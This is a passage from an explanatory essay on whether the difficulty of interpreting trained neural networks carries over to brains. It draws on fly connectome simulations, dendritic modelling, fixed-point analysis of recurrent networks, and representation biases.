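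Several of the model's failures had identifiable causes. All its cells are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting one often changes nothing. A real cell can start a movement by inhibiting another cell that was holding the movement back. The model failed to predict the role of Phantom, a feeding cell that may work this way. It also made a wrong prediction about Usnea, a cell that appears to rely on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly where neuropeptides are important, and cite the results from the worm.

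Like a production language model, this simulation is easier to run than to explain. One way to explain a behaviour is to keep removing cells for as long as the behaviour survives, and this has produced compact circuits for some behaviours. *ApproxBrain* (2026) points out that this method has the same problem as the search for circuits in artificial networks, because parts that matter little individually can be necessary together.

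Researchers can also reason from the map without a simulation. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from the connections of six types of visual cell that the cells probably detect the orientation of lines and edges. Researchers have similarly identified curve detectors from the weights of an image classifier. They could test the classifier's units immediately, whereas testing Seung's predictions requires new recordings from flies.

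### The fly's wiring with trained settings

Shiu and colleagues gave every cell the same properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues instead kept the wiring fixed and used training to find the cells' properties. Their network copies the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. It has 45,669 cells of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

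Cells of one type share their settings, so only 734 numbers were unknown: the resting voltage and speed of each cell type, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. Without the map, the researchers would have had to estimate more than a million connection strengths. They adjusted the 734 numbers by gradient descent until the network could estimate the motion in short film sequences, and used no recordings from flies.

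The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Some visual cells respond more when light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Biologists had established this preference for 32 of the cell types, and the models' median prediction was correct for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones.

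The trained networks suggest how a T4 cell can distinguish upward from downward motion. In the best group of models, a T4c cell receives fast excitation from the centre of its field of view and delayed inhibition from above the centre. An edge moving up crosses the centre first, so the cell responds before the inhibition takes effect. An edge moving down triggers the inhibition first, so the inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation. This explanation agrees with experiments on flies, and a person could use it to build a motion detector by hand.

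But the same wiring and the same training did not always lead to this mechanism. The 50 models fell into three groups:

| Response of T4c cells | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Prefer upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Prefer downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The first two groups' errors on the task differed by less than half a percent. In the models with the wrong direction, two types of cell that inhibit T4c had swapped their preferences for brighter and darker light. The wiring allowed either arrangement. A biologist could rule out the wrong group by recording only from T4c cells, and would then also know the preferences of the two other types.

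Lappalainen and colleagues checked how much the map and the training each contributed. With the real wiring and random settings, the network still predicted which cells prefer brighter light, but it predicted directions of motion poorly. Training did not help much if the network was built using only which types of cell connect, without the detailed pattern of connections between individual cells.

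They also tested the method on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They treated one network as a brain, copied its pattern of connections but not their strengths, and trained the copy on the same task. When the original had 10% of all possible connections, the activity of matching units in the two networks had a typical correlation of 0.85. At 80%, it was only 0.38. A sparse wiring map rules out more of the ways a network could do its task. When the copy also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 however dense the wiring was.

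These results are encouraging for connectomes because real nervous systems are sparse. But the method requires researchers to know what a circuit is for, and the fly's visual system does much more than detect motion. The model also leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulators, which may still matter for the system's other functions.

### What a few recordings add

Two nerve cells are enough to show why a wiring map can leave activity undetermined. Suppose that each inhibits the other with a strength of 1, and each receives a constant outside input of 1. A cell's activity is:

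activity = gain × max(0, 1 − activity of the other cell)

The gain is how strongly the cell responds to its total input, which a wiring map doesn't show. If the gain is 0.5, the cells balance each other. With a gain of 2, one cell silences the other, and the starting conditions determine which. (They could also balance at two-thirds each, but the slightest disturbance would end this.)

| Gain | Activity of cell A | Activity of cell B |
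|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

The wiring alone isn't enough to choose between these rows. If someone with the wiring also knows that the gain is either 0.5 or 2, they can work out the activity of cell B by recording only cell A. Without the wiring, they could infer nothing about B from that recording, because the two cells might excite each other or have no connection.

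Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem for much larger networks. They used a simulated "teacher" network in place of a brain. They gave a "student" network the same connections, but not the teacher's values for properties such as the gain of each cell. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's cells, then checked its predictions for the others.

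The student predicted the unrecorded cells well above chance after matching only a small number of recorded ones. A student without the wiring map failed, even when it matched the recorded cells. The researchers found the same difference in simulations based on two real circuits, one that controls movement in fly larvae and one that tracks the direction an adult fly is facing.

The number of cells they had to record depended on the number of independent patterns in the network's activity, not on the network's size. If thousands of cells mostly rise and fall together in three patterns, recording a few well-chosen cells can be enough to determine what the rest are doing. The theory also identifies which cells would be most informative to record. This is very useful to neuroscientists, who can seldom record a whole brain.

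However, the teacher followed the same kind of equations as the student and differed only in the unknown settings. A living brain has neuropeptides and other influences that the student's equations might leave out, and matching a few cells wouldn't necessarily correct for them.

Researchers could learn more by deliberately disturbing cells and recording what happens. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses the wiring to predict which cells would be most worth stimulating. The paper's analysis suggests that most activity stays within small, largely independent circuits, even though a short path links almost any two cells in the fly's brain. If so, biologists could study many of these circuits separately. The prediction comes from a simplified model of the connectome, so researchers will have to disturb real cells to test it.

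### Larger maps and simulated bodies

The 2024 map covers the fly's brain but not its nerve cord, which is the equivalent of a spinal cord and contains the cells that drive the legs and wings. The BANC map, released in 2025, joins a brain to its nerve cord. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presents a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, made by the HHMI Janelia research campus, Google and partners. The map contains about 166,000 nerve cells, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, and lets biologists compare male and female brains cell by cell.

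Computers can now easily run simulations of this size. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes one with about 166,700 cells on a single programmable chip. It is harder to give the cells realistic properties and to give the simulated brain a body whose movements change what it senses.

Researchers at Janelia presented a virtual fly body at a neuroscience conference in November 2026, Xu Yue (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* ("Scientists use a brain map to predict a virtual fly's movements") for China Science Daily. The team reconstructed a fly's body from high-resolution images. They connected each of its 96 leg muscles to the motor nerve cells that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the cells that carry their signals.

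When the researchers then prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, cells that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like the one in living flies. Activating these cells while the digital fly was walking straight made it turn. This result is stronger evidence than the matching pattern because it tests whether the cells cause the movement. Helen Yang, a neuroscientist who worked on the female connectome, called the approach very promising and looked forward to trying the model after its release.

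Other groups have also connected fly wiring to virtual bodies. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the brain's wiring as the structure of a controller for a walking body. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) uses the BANC map without training, so its results can't come from settings chosen to produce a behaviour.

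When a model built from a wiring map is also trained, it is easy to credit the wiring for abilities that came from the training. After the male map came out, people posted videos of virtual fly brains that seemed to play Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind them and found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run a full loop from sensing to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said that it had overtrained on one piece of music, failed on others and made little use of what it saw. Shiu and colleagues shuffled the wiring of their untrained model for comparison. Shuffling the wiring of a trained model and repeating the training would show how much of its performance depends on the fly's wiring.

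### One nerve cell as a deep network

Most of these simulations treat a nerve cell much as an artificial network treats a unit, by adding up its inputs and applying a simple rule. This drastically simplifies many cells. A cell in the cerebral cortex of a mammal receives its inputs through synapses on long branches called dendrites. Two active synapses side by side on a branch can have more effect than the same two on separate branches, partly because of NMDA receptors, which let current in only if a chemical signal binds to them and the voltage around them is already high.

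An imaginary cell has two branches, with synapses 1 and 2 on one and 3 and 4 on the other. Each branch passes on a signal only if both of its synapses are active, and one such signal is enough to make the cell fire. Synapses 1 and 2 together make it fire, and so do 3 and 4, but 1 and 3 do not, and nor do 2 and 4. No single unit with a threshold can do this, for the same reason that it can't compute exclusive-or. Whatever its weights, the totals for the two pairs that should make it fire have the same sum as the totals for the two that should not, so if both of the first two totals exceed the threshold, at least one of the others must too. An artificial network would therefore need at least one hidden layer to imitate this cell.

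Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a large cell from a rat's cortex. The networks needed between five and eight layers to accurately predict the cell's spikes to the nearest millisecond from the signals at its synapses. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Much of the complexity therefore came from the way synapses interact on the cell's branches.

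Human cells appear to be even harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* applies the same method to simulated cells from the upper layers of the human and rat cortex. Networks with 128 units per layer were less accurate for the human cell than for the rat cell at every depth tested. The study attributes this to the human cell's larger and more elaborate dendrites and to its NMDA receptors, which respond more sharply to voltage.

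The number of layers measures how hard a cell is to copy with a particular kind of network, and the number need not match the steps in anything the cell does. A network might need several layers to reproduce the exact timing of spikes, even if the rest of the brain doesn't use that timing. A complicated cell can also do a simple unit's job. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) used the learning rule for a single artificial unit to train a detailed model of a cortical cell to sort patterns into two groups. The model did about as well as the unit.

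The fly models give some idea of when the details matter. Shiu and colleagues ignored the shapes of cells and still made mostly correct predictions about feeding. Lappalainen and colleagues could treat most visual cells as single points because the cells are small. They made an exception for CT1, a cell that spans the whole visual system and whose parts work almost independently. They gave it a separate compartment for each of 721 columns in each of two regions, so more than 1,400 units represent this one cell.

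## Does the difficulty carry over to brains?

The inference from networks to brains, which Barrett and colleagues drew in 2018, has four steps:

- Artificial networks have simpler parts than brains, and researchers have full access to them.
- Researchers still can't explain how trained networks do what they do.
- Brains have more complicated parts, and researchers have far less access to them.
- Computation in brains will therefore be even harder to explain.

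Chris Olah made a similar argument to neuroscientists at the 2026 Cosyne conference. According to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he said that language models are easier to study than the brain, so if researchers can't figure out the models, they probably can't figure out the brain either. The attendee agreed but thought Olah had misjudged his audience, because many people who want to study intelligent systems have moved to AI, and those who stayed in neuroscience tend to want to understand animals.

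The conclusion follows only if brains share whatever makes networks hard to explain. Barrett and colleagues themselves noted that brains send spikes, have to save energy, and probably don't learn the way artificial networks do. Analysis methods that work on networks may therefore not suit brains, and the obstacles to understanding them may differ too.

### Simple parts and large networks

A unit is simpler than a nerve cell, but an artificial network can have more units than a small brain has nerve cells. Llama 3.1 8B has about 460,000 hidden units, more than three times the number of nerve cells in a fruit fly's brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells. Artificial networks are clearly simpler only when compared with larger brains, such as those of mammals.

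Many units in an image classifier are also copies of one another, because the network applies the same weights at every position. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah counts about 1,000 different units in the early layers of InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million cells in the first visual area of the human cortex. At one minute per cell, a researcher would need 285 years to look at all the cells in that area. Brains also contain repeated cells, although the copies are less exact. The fly's motion-detecting system has 45,669 cells but only 64 types.

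Olah also points out that recordings from artificial units have no noise and that the units never tire. He thought feature visualisation was especially valuable because everything in the picture is there because it raised the unit's activation. Researchers usually need an artificial network as a stand-in to make such a picture for a nerve cell, and the picture may contain things that affect only the stand-in. Cammarata's later account of the cat-and-car unit suggests that the method can mislead even when it is used on an artificial network.

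Some artificial networks are much better understood than others, and size doesn't explain the difference. The network that adds on a clock face has about 500 times as many parameters as the one ARC failed to explain. Since the number of parts is a poor guide to how hard a system is to explain, the inference from artificial networks to brains needs a better account of what causes the difficulty.

### A world with no short description

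Lillicrap and Kording trace the difficulty to the world a network learns from. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules can never lose. Nobody knows a short list of rules for playing Go that well. If a game of Go lasts 800 moves, with 100 plausible choices at each move, there are 100^800, or 10^1600, possible games. A rule that excluded half of them would still leave 5 × 10^1599. They expect that adding the remaining rules to any short list of good ones would still improve play considerably.

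Everyday knowledge includes many facts that no one could derive from a principle. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. People can also recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object. A system that copes with such a world has to store much of this detail, so a complete description of the system can't be short. Brains also learn from the world, so the argument applies to them.

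This fits the clock network, which learned a task with a short mathematical description. It doesn't fit ARC's network, whose task is fully described as "find the second-largest of ten numbers." Training can evidently produce a complicated solution to a simple problem. A network that stores many facts may also be simple to understand, since storing them doesn't necessarily require complicated machinery. A person can understand how a dictionary is arranged without knowing most of the words in it. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this possibility, and hope that people can understand how a brain turns experience into computation even if the experience is too long to describe.

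They advise studying architectures, objectives and learning rules, which take up only a few pages of code even for a network that nobody can explain after training. For brains, the counterparts are anatomy, development and the rules by which synapses change. The human genome contains at most 6 billion bits, less than a tenth of a bit for each of the brain's roughly hundred billion nerve cells, so it can't list their connections one by one. Researchers who followed this advice would search wiring maps for recurring patterns that genes probably specify, and pay less attention to which individual cells connect. In experiments that stimulate cells, they would concentrate on signals that guide learning.

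Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, examine this approach, which they call the deep learning framework. The researcher chooses the architecture, learning rule and objective, and training produces the rest. Saxe and colleagues welcome networks as models of the brain but object to the stronger claim that any structured theory of perception or thought is a "just so story". The framework gives neuroscientists little guidance on which design choices to test, and the resulting work can be hard to distinguish from AI research. It also risks discarding what neuroscientists have already learned. Saxe and colleagues cite detailed accounts of rodent navigation, birdsong and monkey eye movements, which are evidence that brains are not always harder to explain than networks.

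One proposal is to test learning rules by what changes during practice. Suppose an animal learns to judge whether a pattern of stripes tilts slightly left or right of vertical. A cell tuned to vertical stripes fires most, but a small tilt hardly changes its firing because its tuning curve is flat at the top. Cells tuned to somewhat different angles fire less but carry more information about the tilt.

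| Learning rule | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | The most informative cells change most, and later stages of processing change earlier and more |
| Correlational Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells active together | The most active cells change most |
| Contrastive Hebbian learning, which compares activity with and without the right answer | Later stages change far more than earlier ones |
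| Predictive coding with inhibitory feedback | Earlier stages change more than later ones |

An experiment could rule out some of these four rules without explaining the finished circuit. It would not identify the exact rule, because two of the four predict larger changes in later stages.

Studying learning can also reveal things that the finished weights don't show. Saxe and colleagues describe networks without a nonlinear function, which are simple enough for mathematicians to calculate the whole course of learning. Those with several layers learn to distinguish animals from plants before roses from daisies, and they make temporary mistakes along the way, like children who think worms have bones. A network with a single layer of weights reaches the same final solution without going through these stages.

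But a learning rule doesn't explain any particular result of learning. On his research page, *Reverse engineering trained networks*, the neuroscientist Omri Barak compares this to knowing roughly how evolution works without knowing the biology of a specific organism. The 50 trained fly models, for example, shared their wiring, objective and learning rule but did not all predict the same preferred direction of motion for T4c cells.

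### A temperature for brains

Many neuroscientists hope to find a way of describing brains that is above the level of single cells and simple enough to communicate. Temperature and pressure describe a gas in this way, and they are enough to predict a great deal about it even though nobody can list the state of every atom. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a gas is a poor comparison because its atoms are identical, interchangeable and quick to lose any trace of their past, while each nerve cell may be unique and have a memory that goes back to the animal's birth.

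The fly simulation supports them. Swapping two atoms doesn't change a gas's temperature, but when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, the simulated fly almost always stopped responding to sugar. Cells can still be partly interchangeable. Lappalainen and colleagues gave all cells of a type the same settings and correctly predicted many of the cells' responses.

Lillicrap and Kording's stronger objection is that a middle-level model of object recognition that worked would have to recognise objects, and it couldn't do so without the facts about balloons. They accept that simplified models can be useful, for instance in predicting eye movements, and that some functions are simple enough to model well, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves.

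In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) offer a newer version of the comparison with physics. They think the obstacle to a theory is complexity, since nothing about training is hidden. Their proposed "learning mechanics" would predict averages and other broad statistics, such as how a network's performance depends on its size. They don't want it to describe everything, and compare a theory that did to a map as large as the world.

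This theory is compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's view because it is mainly about learning. A law that predicts how many mistakes a larger classifier will make doesn't explain how the classifier recognises a cat. Simon and colleagues expect mechanistic interpretability to supply that kind of explanation, complementing the theory as biology complements physics.

### Where brains may be easier

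Lillicrap and Kording suggest that strong modularity, approximate linearity or high noise could make real brains easier to understand than artificial networks. Each would reduce what an explanation has to cover:

- In a modular brain, researchers can study one part without following everything else. This helped engineers with the microprocessor, although they already knew where its modules began and ended.
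- If the effects of ten inputs simply add up, ten experiments are enough to measure them. If any combination can have its own effect, there are 1,024 combinations to test.
- A noisy cell can't reliably signal very small differences, so an explanation of that cell can ignore them. A large group of cells can average out much of the noise, however, so the group may still use differences that no single cell can.

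The biological limits that Whittington and Dorrell describe may help too, because they rule out many arrangements of activity that would otherwise be equivalent. Suppose two units have to represent A and B, which are each present half the time, independently of each other. The units could represent one each, or they could hold (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. A mathematical network can use either arrangement equally well. A nerve cell can't fire at a negative rate, so the cell holding (A − B)/√2 would need a constant 0.71 added to its activity to keep it from falling below zero.

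| Present | One unit each | Mixed units | Mixed, with no negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.71 |
| A only | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 1.41 |
| B only | 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, 0 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | 1.41, 0.71 |

If energy use grows with the square of activity, the first two arrangements each use 1 unit of energy on average, and the last uses 1.5. Pressure on a brain to save energy would therefore favour one cell for A and another for B, which is also the easiest arrangement for a researcher to read.

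Wiring also takes up space, which helps keep connections sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues found sparse wiring maps more informative than dense ones. Evolution also gives animals of the same species many of the same cell types and circuits, so biologists can find the same named cell in every worm.

These advantages have limits. Saxe and colleagues note that single cells in areas such as the prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory and the choice of actions, often respond to several task variables and to combinations of them. Such cells don't fit the first arrangement in the table. What a group of cells represents can also drift over days, for reasons researchers don't yet understand, so an explanation that is right one week may need revising later. Dendrites can make one cell as hard to imitate as a deep network, and neuropeptides carry signals that no wiring map shows.

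The inference from artificial networks to brains is therefore stronger for some brain functions than for others. It is most convincing for abilities that a mammal learns from a complicated world, such as recognising objects, because brains then share the obstacle that Lillicrap and Kording describe and have others of their own. It is much weaker for small inherited circuits. Researchers can explain the crab's stomach rhythm and the fly's motion detector in a few sentences, which they can't yet do for many artificial networks.

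### Recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks

The best evidence that understanding networks can help explain brains comes from recurrent networks, whose units feed back to one another so that their activity depends on what happened earlier. Neuroscientists train these networks on the kinds of tasks they give to animals. Saxe and colleagues cite networks that learned to weigh evidence, judge a time interval or hold something in memory, and whose collective activity resembled that of animals' brains. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) reports that networks with biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, can also reproduce the varied responses of single cells.

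Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a way to find out how such a network works. They treat its activity, x, as a point that moves through a space with one dimension for each unit. The speed and direction of this movement are:

dx/dt = F(x) = −x + J·h(x) + B·u

J contains the weights between units, h is each unit's fixed function, and B·u is the input. At a fixed point, F(x) is zero and the activity stays where it is. An attractor is a fixed point that draws in nearby activity. A saddle draws activity in from some directions and pushes it away in others. Running the network will eventually reveal an attractor, but activity slides off a saddle. Sussillo and Barak therefore search for places where this quantity is as small as possible:

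q(x) = ½·|F(x)|²

They illustrate the method with two variables:

dx1/dt = (1 − x1²)·x2

dx2/dt = x1/2 − x2

Both rates are zero at (1, 0.5), at (−1, −0.5) and at (0, 0). The first two points are attractors. Close to (0, 0), x1² is so small that the equations are almost linear and easy to solve. A small displacement shrinks at a rate of 1.37 in one direction and grows at a rate of 0.37 in another. So (0, 0) is a saddle, and activity that approaches it ends up at one attractor or the other.

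Sussillo and Barak then analysed a network of 1,000 units that stores three independent bits. Brief pulses of +1 or −1 arrive on three inputs, and each output must hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input. The researchers found eight attractors, one for each possible combination of the three bits. Most of the other 18 fixed points were saddles between the memories. When the researchers gradually strengthened a pulse, the activity came closer to a saddle and then crossed over to the new memory, which explains why a weak pulse leaves the memory unchanged and a stronger one flips it.

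They also looked for slow points, where activity moves only slightly. A 100-unit network that averaged the last two pulses stored them as a position on an almost flat sheet of slow points. Using a series of linear approximations, the researchers could predict with fairly small errors how the network moved from one stored pair to the next. When they added random noise to the weights, the sheet deteriorated but remained recognisable.

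A map of eight memories and the passes between them is a working middle-level description of the network. It is far shorter than a list of the weights, and it predicts the effects of new inputs. But Sussillo and Barak chose simple tasks, and left open whether the method would help with more complicated ones.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks to find out how much depends on the particular network (*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, 2019). They used 96 combinations of architecture, unit function, size and penalty on large weights, with 30 sets of random starting weights for each. The tasks were the three-bit memory, producing a wave at a requested frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other.

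The shape of the activity differed systematically between architectures, but the arrangement of fixed points varied much less. For the memory task, the researchers drew each network as a graph of fixed points and the routes between them, and the graphs were very similar across architectures. They had to leave out the networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which were fewer than 10% of the total.

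On the adding task, all the architectures kept the running total as a position along a line of approximate fixed points. To do this, a network needs at least one pattern of activity that hardly fades. If a pattern kept only 90% of its strength at each step, 4% would remain after the task's 30 steps. The architectures carried out this shared strategy differently. The simplest used a single lasting pattern, while more elaborate ones spread the total over many.

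Maheswaranathan and colleagues explain that if nearly every network that solves a task has a certain property, the task itself probably requires it, and a brain that solves the task is likely to have it too. Finding the property in a brain therefore reveals little about how the brain's circuit is built. Properties that vary between architectures are more useful for this, because they can rule some architectures out.

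Other tasks also have more than one solution. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that a variety of behaviours came from only a handful of mechanisms, and that measurements possible in an animal could partly predict which mechanism a network used. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants* (2026), networks trained on the same task also developed different internal structures, although in most training runs the units behind one of the rhythms remained relatively independent of the others. An explanation of one trained network is therefore a hypothesis about the brain, and a better one if it holds for many networks.

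Networks can also reuse their parts. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* applies fixed-point analysis to networks that perform many tasks, and finds that the networks use the same patterns of changing activity in several tasks. If brains do this too, the number of mechanisms to explain could grow more slowly than the number of abilities.

### Strong signals and important signals

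Comparisons between networks and brains usually start from activity, which can mislead in the same way in both. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that gives two yes-or-no answers about each input. One answer depends on an easy feature, which a weighted sum can detect, and the other on a hard feature, which takes several nonlinear steps. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer reads out both answers in the same way. But in the layer before that, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in activity and the hard one for only about 5%.

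This can happen with only two units. Suppose the first is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total. The output can give the second unit three times as much weight, and both answers will be equally reliable.

Lampinen and colleagues found two main reasons why easy features take up more of a network's activity than hard ones. One reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the activity. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The other is that a hard feature can have several different solutions, as exclusive-or does, which spreads its signal over more dimensions.

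Many standard methods treat a large share of the variance as a sign of importance. Principal components showed clear groups for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more strongly to the easy one. Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by which inputs each represents similarly. By this measure, the network that computed both features was very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, while networks trained only on the same hard task were not particularly similar to one another.

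Similarity scores can fail to show whether a network has been trained. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared trained recurrent networks with untrained ones, and some of these pairs scored higher than two trained networks with different unit functions. Saxe and colleagues report a related problem in comparisons with brains. The best image classifiers could account for 60% of the variance in the responses of cells in a late visual area of monkeys' brains, but classifiers substantially worse at recognising images accounted for only 5% less. A high score may mostly reflect features that any visual system would represent strongly.

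Neuroscientists often judge a model against a "noise ceiling", which is how well one animal's activity predicts another's. If two animals compute a hard feature in different ways, their activity will differ, and that difference will lower the ceiling just as noise would. A model could then reach the ceiling without computing the feature.

Interventions solve only part of the problem, because researchers usually intervene on signals they have already found. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other causes and make one mechanism look like the only one. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, so that researchers notice when the known signals don't account for all of it. This is much harder for an animal than for a system that only gives two yes-or-no answers. Neuroscientists don't yet know whether brains have the same bias, and they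 can't rule it out by looking only at the strongest signals.

### Rules of inference for both fields

The two fields already share many of their tools. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a linear probe is essentially the same method that neuroscientists use to decode information from brain scans. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, go further and propose rules for what researchers may conclude from such tools. They begin from the principle that every result depends partly on how researchers measure it, and add five more:

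| Rule | Example from brains | Example from artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis | Groups of prefrontal cells still carry task information when the selective cells are left out | A unit's selectivity can be a poor guide to its importance |
| Separate information that is present from information that is used | Many visual areas carry an object's category, but only some predict what a person reports | Language models encode grammatical facts that their task doesn't need |
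| Separate having an effect from having a particular job | Silencing a song area in zebra finches stops their song, but after permanent damage they recover it | Later parts partly make up for a missing attention head |
| Separate the jobs of parts from how the parts work together | Each half of a mouse's brain can restore a planned movement in the other | (none given) |
| Look for what stays the same across conditions | (none given) | An algorithm can persist while the parts that carry it out change |

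The zebra finch experiments show why the effect of silencing a brain area is weak evidence about what that area normally does. If the area produced the song by itself, permanent damage to it should have ended the singing for good. The birds' recovery suggests that sudden silencing also disrupted other areas that depended on its signals. A researcher who had tried only silencing or only permanent damage could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

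In the mouse experiment, cells on both sides of the brain were active while the animal waited to make a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. These results suggest that each side can keep the plan and restore it in the other. Like the four-unit logic network, the mouse has a backup that silencing one part at a time would not reveal.

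These rules are better at catching unjustified conclusions than at finding explanations, and ARC could not have used any of them to work out how its network works. They still support part of the inference from networks to brains. Researchers in both fields have mistaken a readable signal for a mechanism. Complete access to networks did not prevent this mistake, so better recordings alone are unlikely to prevent it in brains.

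Hu and colleagues add that attributing a model's mechanism to the world outside the model requires independent evidence. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) makes a similar point about large models trained to predict brain activity, comparing them to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' movements without explaining them. The recurrent networks suggest an experiment that could provide such evidence. If an animal stores a choice as one of two attractors with a saddle between them, the effect of a weak push to the relevant cells should fade and leave the choice unchanged, while a slightly stronger push should reverse it.
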